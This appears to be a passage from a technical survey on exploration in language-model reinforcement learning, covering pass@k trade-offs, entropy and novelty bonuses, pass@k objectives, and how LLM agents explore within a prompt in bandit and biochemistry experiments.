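Researchers often measure exploration by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while the trained model solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

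Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found models trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as their base models, or worse, at large k. This suggests that training sometimes only shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already produce.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern on the training problems themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO, counted every problem solved at any point in training, and compared the total with what the untrained model solved in the same number of samples. GRPO had solved more problems early in training but fewer by the end. As the model settled on one answer for each solved problem, it also produced fewer different answers to the unsolved ones. Unsolved problems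 give no learning signal, so this change must have come from training on the solved ones.

The size of the effect depends on the problems, the model and k. The table shows pass@32, in percent, from Yeo and colleagues' tests.

| Test | 4B base | 4B after GRPO | 8B base | 8B after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
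| HMMT 2026 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| MATH500-H | 82.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

The smaller model did worse on one test and better on three, while the larger model did worse on four and better on one. Some of these differences come from a single problem, and 32 tries is well below the hundreds at which the drop is clearest.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even with many samples. A model that guessed evenly among 50 answers, one of them correct, would have a 99% chance of picking the correct one at least once in 256 tries. A base model's lead at very large k is therefore weak evidence that it can reach the correct answers by reasoning, unless someone also checks the reasoning.

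### Entropy bonuses over long answers

Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens per answer, and an entropy bonus acts on every one of them. If the bonus moves 0.1% of the probability at each step to tokens that make no sense there, a 50-token answer will contain such a token 5% of the time, but an 8,000-token answer almost always will. Everything the model writes after that token builds on it.

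Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, explain why the bonus favours such tokens. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. But fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary typically have a probability above one in a million, so evening out the probabilities mostly makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Hu and colleagues prove that a factor in the entropy gradient is large for nearly every one of these unlikely tokens, and that its total grows with vocabulary size and answer length. The actual update also multiplies this factor by each token's tiny probability, so the result doesn't prove that training fails, and they call the total a diagnostic. The direct evidence is a training run in which a bonus weight of 0.05 drove the model towards choosing tokens uniformly at random.

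Their alternative, Info-GRPO, varies whole solutions instead of single tokens. During training, the model writes half of its responses to each prompt with an extra line in the prompt that gives a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10. The objective lowers entropy given the seed and, more weakly, raises it for prompts without one. The model thus learns to reason consistently for each seed but differently across seeds. Posterior sampling gets deep exploration in a similar way, by keeping one hypothesis for a whole episode, but Info-GRPO's seeds don't represent beliefs.

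On AIME 2024, Info-GRPO scored 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points above GRPO across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over five tests rose only from 41.2% to 41.4%. PAEC keeps the entropy bonus but concentrates it on tokens where the model's top two choices are close. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of majority voting over several answers rose from 35.5% to 41.6%, but the average single answer was hardly better than with an earlier method that adapts the bonus's strength.

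### Rewarding answers that are new

A novelty bonus requires a way to tell which answers are new. Song and colleagues count final answers, which is practical because there are few distinct ones. If the model has given an answer to a problem N times, the bonus for that answer is 1/√N, as in the tabular methods.

This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve its test results, probably because the usual argument for 1/√N doesn't apply. In a bandit, the bonus covers the error in an average of random rewards. Here the checker is deterministic, so one try settles whether an answer is right, and rewarding the model for repeating a known wrong answer wastes samples. Song and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until an answer has appeared four times and negative after that. A separate method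 penalises repeated answers within the current batch, which is meant to keep the trained model's outputs varied. Both methods did better than GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32, averaged over three runs.

Counting answers works only where answers are short and easy to compare. It cannot distinguish two proofs of the same theorem, and two essays almost never match. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead compares responses by the model's internal activations. The method averages the last layer's activations over all tokens of a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The novelty score is the square of the uncertainty term in LSVI-UCB, with these numbers as the features and the responses selected so far as the data. If the feature vectors have length 1, a response initially scores 1. Once the agent has selected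 it, an identical response scores 0.5, while one with perpendicular features still scores 1.

They first tested the measure without training the model. The model wrote many responses to each problem, and the method repeatedly picked the most novel one to check. With Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, this improved the efficiency of checking by over 50% on four of the tests, which covered mathematics, code and a number puzzle. Needing fewer checks is useful when an expert has to do them, but the method doesn't reduce computation because the model still has to write all the responses.

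In training, they added the novelty score to each response's reward as a bonus. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 tries as one trained with plain GRPO solved in 256. With many tries, plain GRPO did worse than the base model, and the bonus removed that drop. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to cause the loss that Yue and colleagues reported. However, an earlier method that rewards unlikely correct answers did slightly better on AIME 2024 with fewer than 64 tries.

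During training, the bonus measures how much a response differs from the others in the current group for the same prompt only. It does not shrink as the agent learns which kinds of response succeed, so it measures diversity more than epistemic uncertainty. Random network distillation bases its bonus on a longer history, because its predictor learns from everything the agent has visited. Tuyls and colleagues decided against it because its extra networks would add a lot of complexity at the scale of language models.

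Another option is to reward pass@k directly instead of adding a bonus. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) build on a rule that credits a response only for how much it improves on the best of K − 1 others. With K = 8, a correct response gets 93% of full credit on average if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, but only 0.8% if the model solves it half the time, because at least one of the other seven responses would almost certainly be correct too. They reduced the noise in these updates, which raised average pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over the previous version of the method.

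All of these training methods can reward only what the model writes. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a billion, neither a bonus nor a pass@k objective can reinforce it until training on similar answers has made it more likely.

### Exploring within a prompt

A language model can also face an exploration problem while someone is using it. An agent that runs experiments or delegates work receives each result as text in its prompt and must choose the next action while its weights stay fixed. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this ability in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 using simple bandit problems. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step from a prepared summary of its results.

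*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reported that a newer model had the same difficulty. An agent had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time, the same rates as arms B and A in the running example. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each agent and how well that had gone. The study ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5 through 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three models usually settled on one agent, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stayed with it. An upper-confidence-bound rule kept testing both agents and moved towards the better one.

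The models explored poorly here because they committed to an agent after a handful of results and did not reconsider. Choosing the worse agent does not by itself show poor exploration. After 25 tries of each agent, the difference between their averages is typically off by 0.14, which is more than the true difference of 0.1. Staying with the worse agent for all 50 rounds also yields only five fewer correct answers on average than staying with the better one. In larger tests with several agents, telling the models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than choosing at random. Using a LinUCB-style formula to choose the agent improved results substantially.

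More reasoning helps models use evidence more than it helps them collect it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured the two skills separately, using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without any reward, and then names the biased one. Perfect play succeeds 68% of the time, while people and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded about 61% of the time. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Every model chose buttons less well than people did. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be biased, so the models' poorer choices don't mean that they explored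 too little.

Poor choices of experiment matter more in a laboratory, where each experiment costs money. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven data sets from biochemistry and materials science, using a lookup table to supply results instead of running new experiments. In one data set, the models could test 100 of 159,129 variants of a protein, in ten batches of ten. Neither this study nor Choi and colleagues' two-agent test, which included nothing newer than GPT-5, covers models released later in 2026.

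The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. But when a trace expressed a stronger intention to explore, the chosen experiments were no rarer and no further from the earlier ones, and covered only slightly more new ground. The models kept choosing candidates close to those already listed in the prompt and avoided the regions where a statistical model was most uncertain. Reasoning made this worse. Akke and colleagues argue that the models intend to explore but cannot tell where the uncertainty is. As evidence, they report that explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration.

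Akke and colleagues gave the agents a tool that supplied the missing estimate by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The tool also ranked candidates by rules such as an upper confidence bound. With it, the agents' choices began to match their stated intentions and moved about halfway towards the uncertainty-seeking behaviour of the statistical methods. When the list of past results was also removed from the prompt, so that the agents could learn from the data only through the tool, their choices were about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling.

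Better exploration did not reliably lead to better discoveries. Neither the tool nor removing the list consistently improved the best candidate found. Wide exploration may work better on some of these data sets and careful local search on others, but seven data sets are too few to confirm this. On average, no version of the language models beat the best statistical method for each data set, though this comparison is demanding because Akke and colleagues picked that method after seeing the results.
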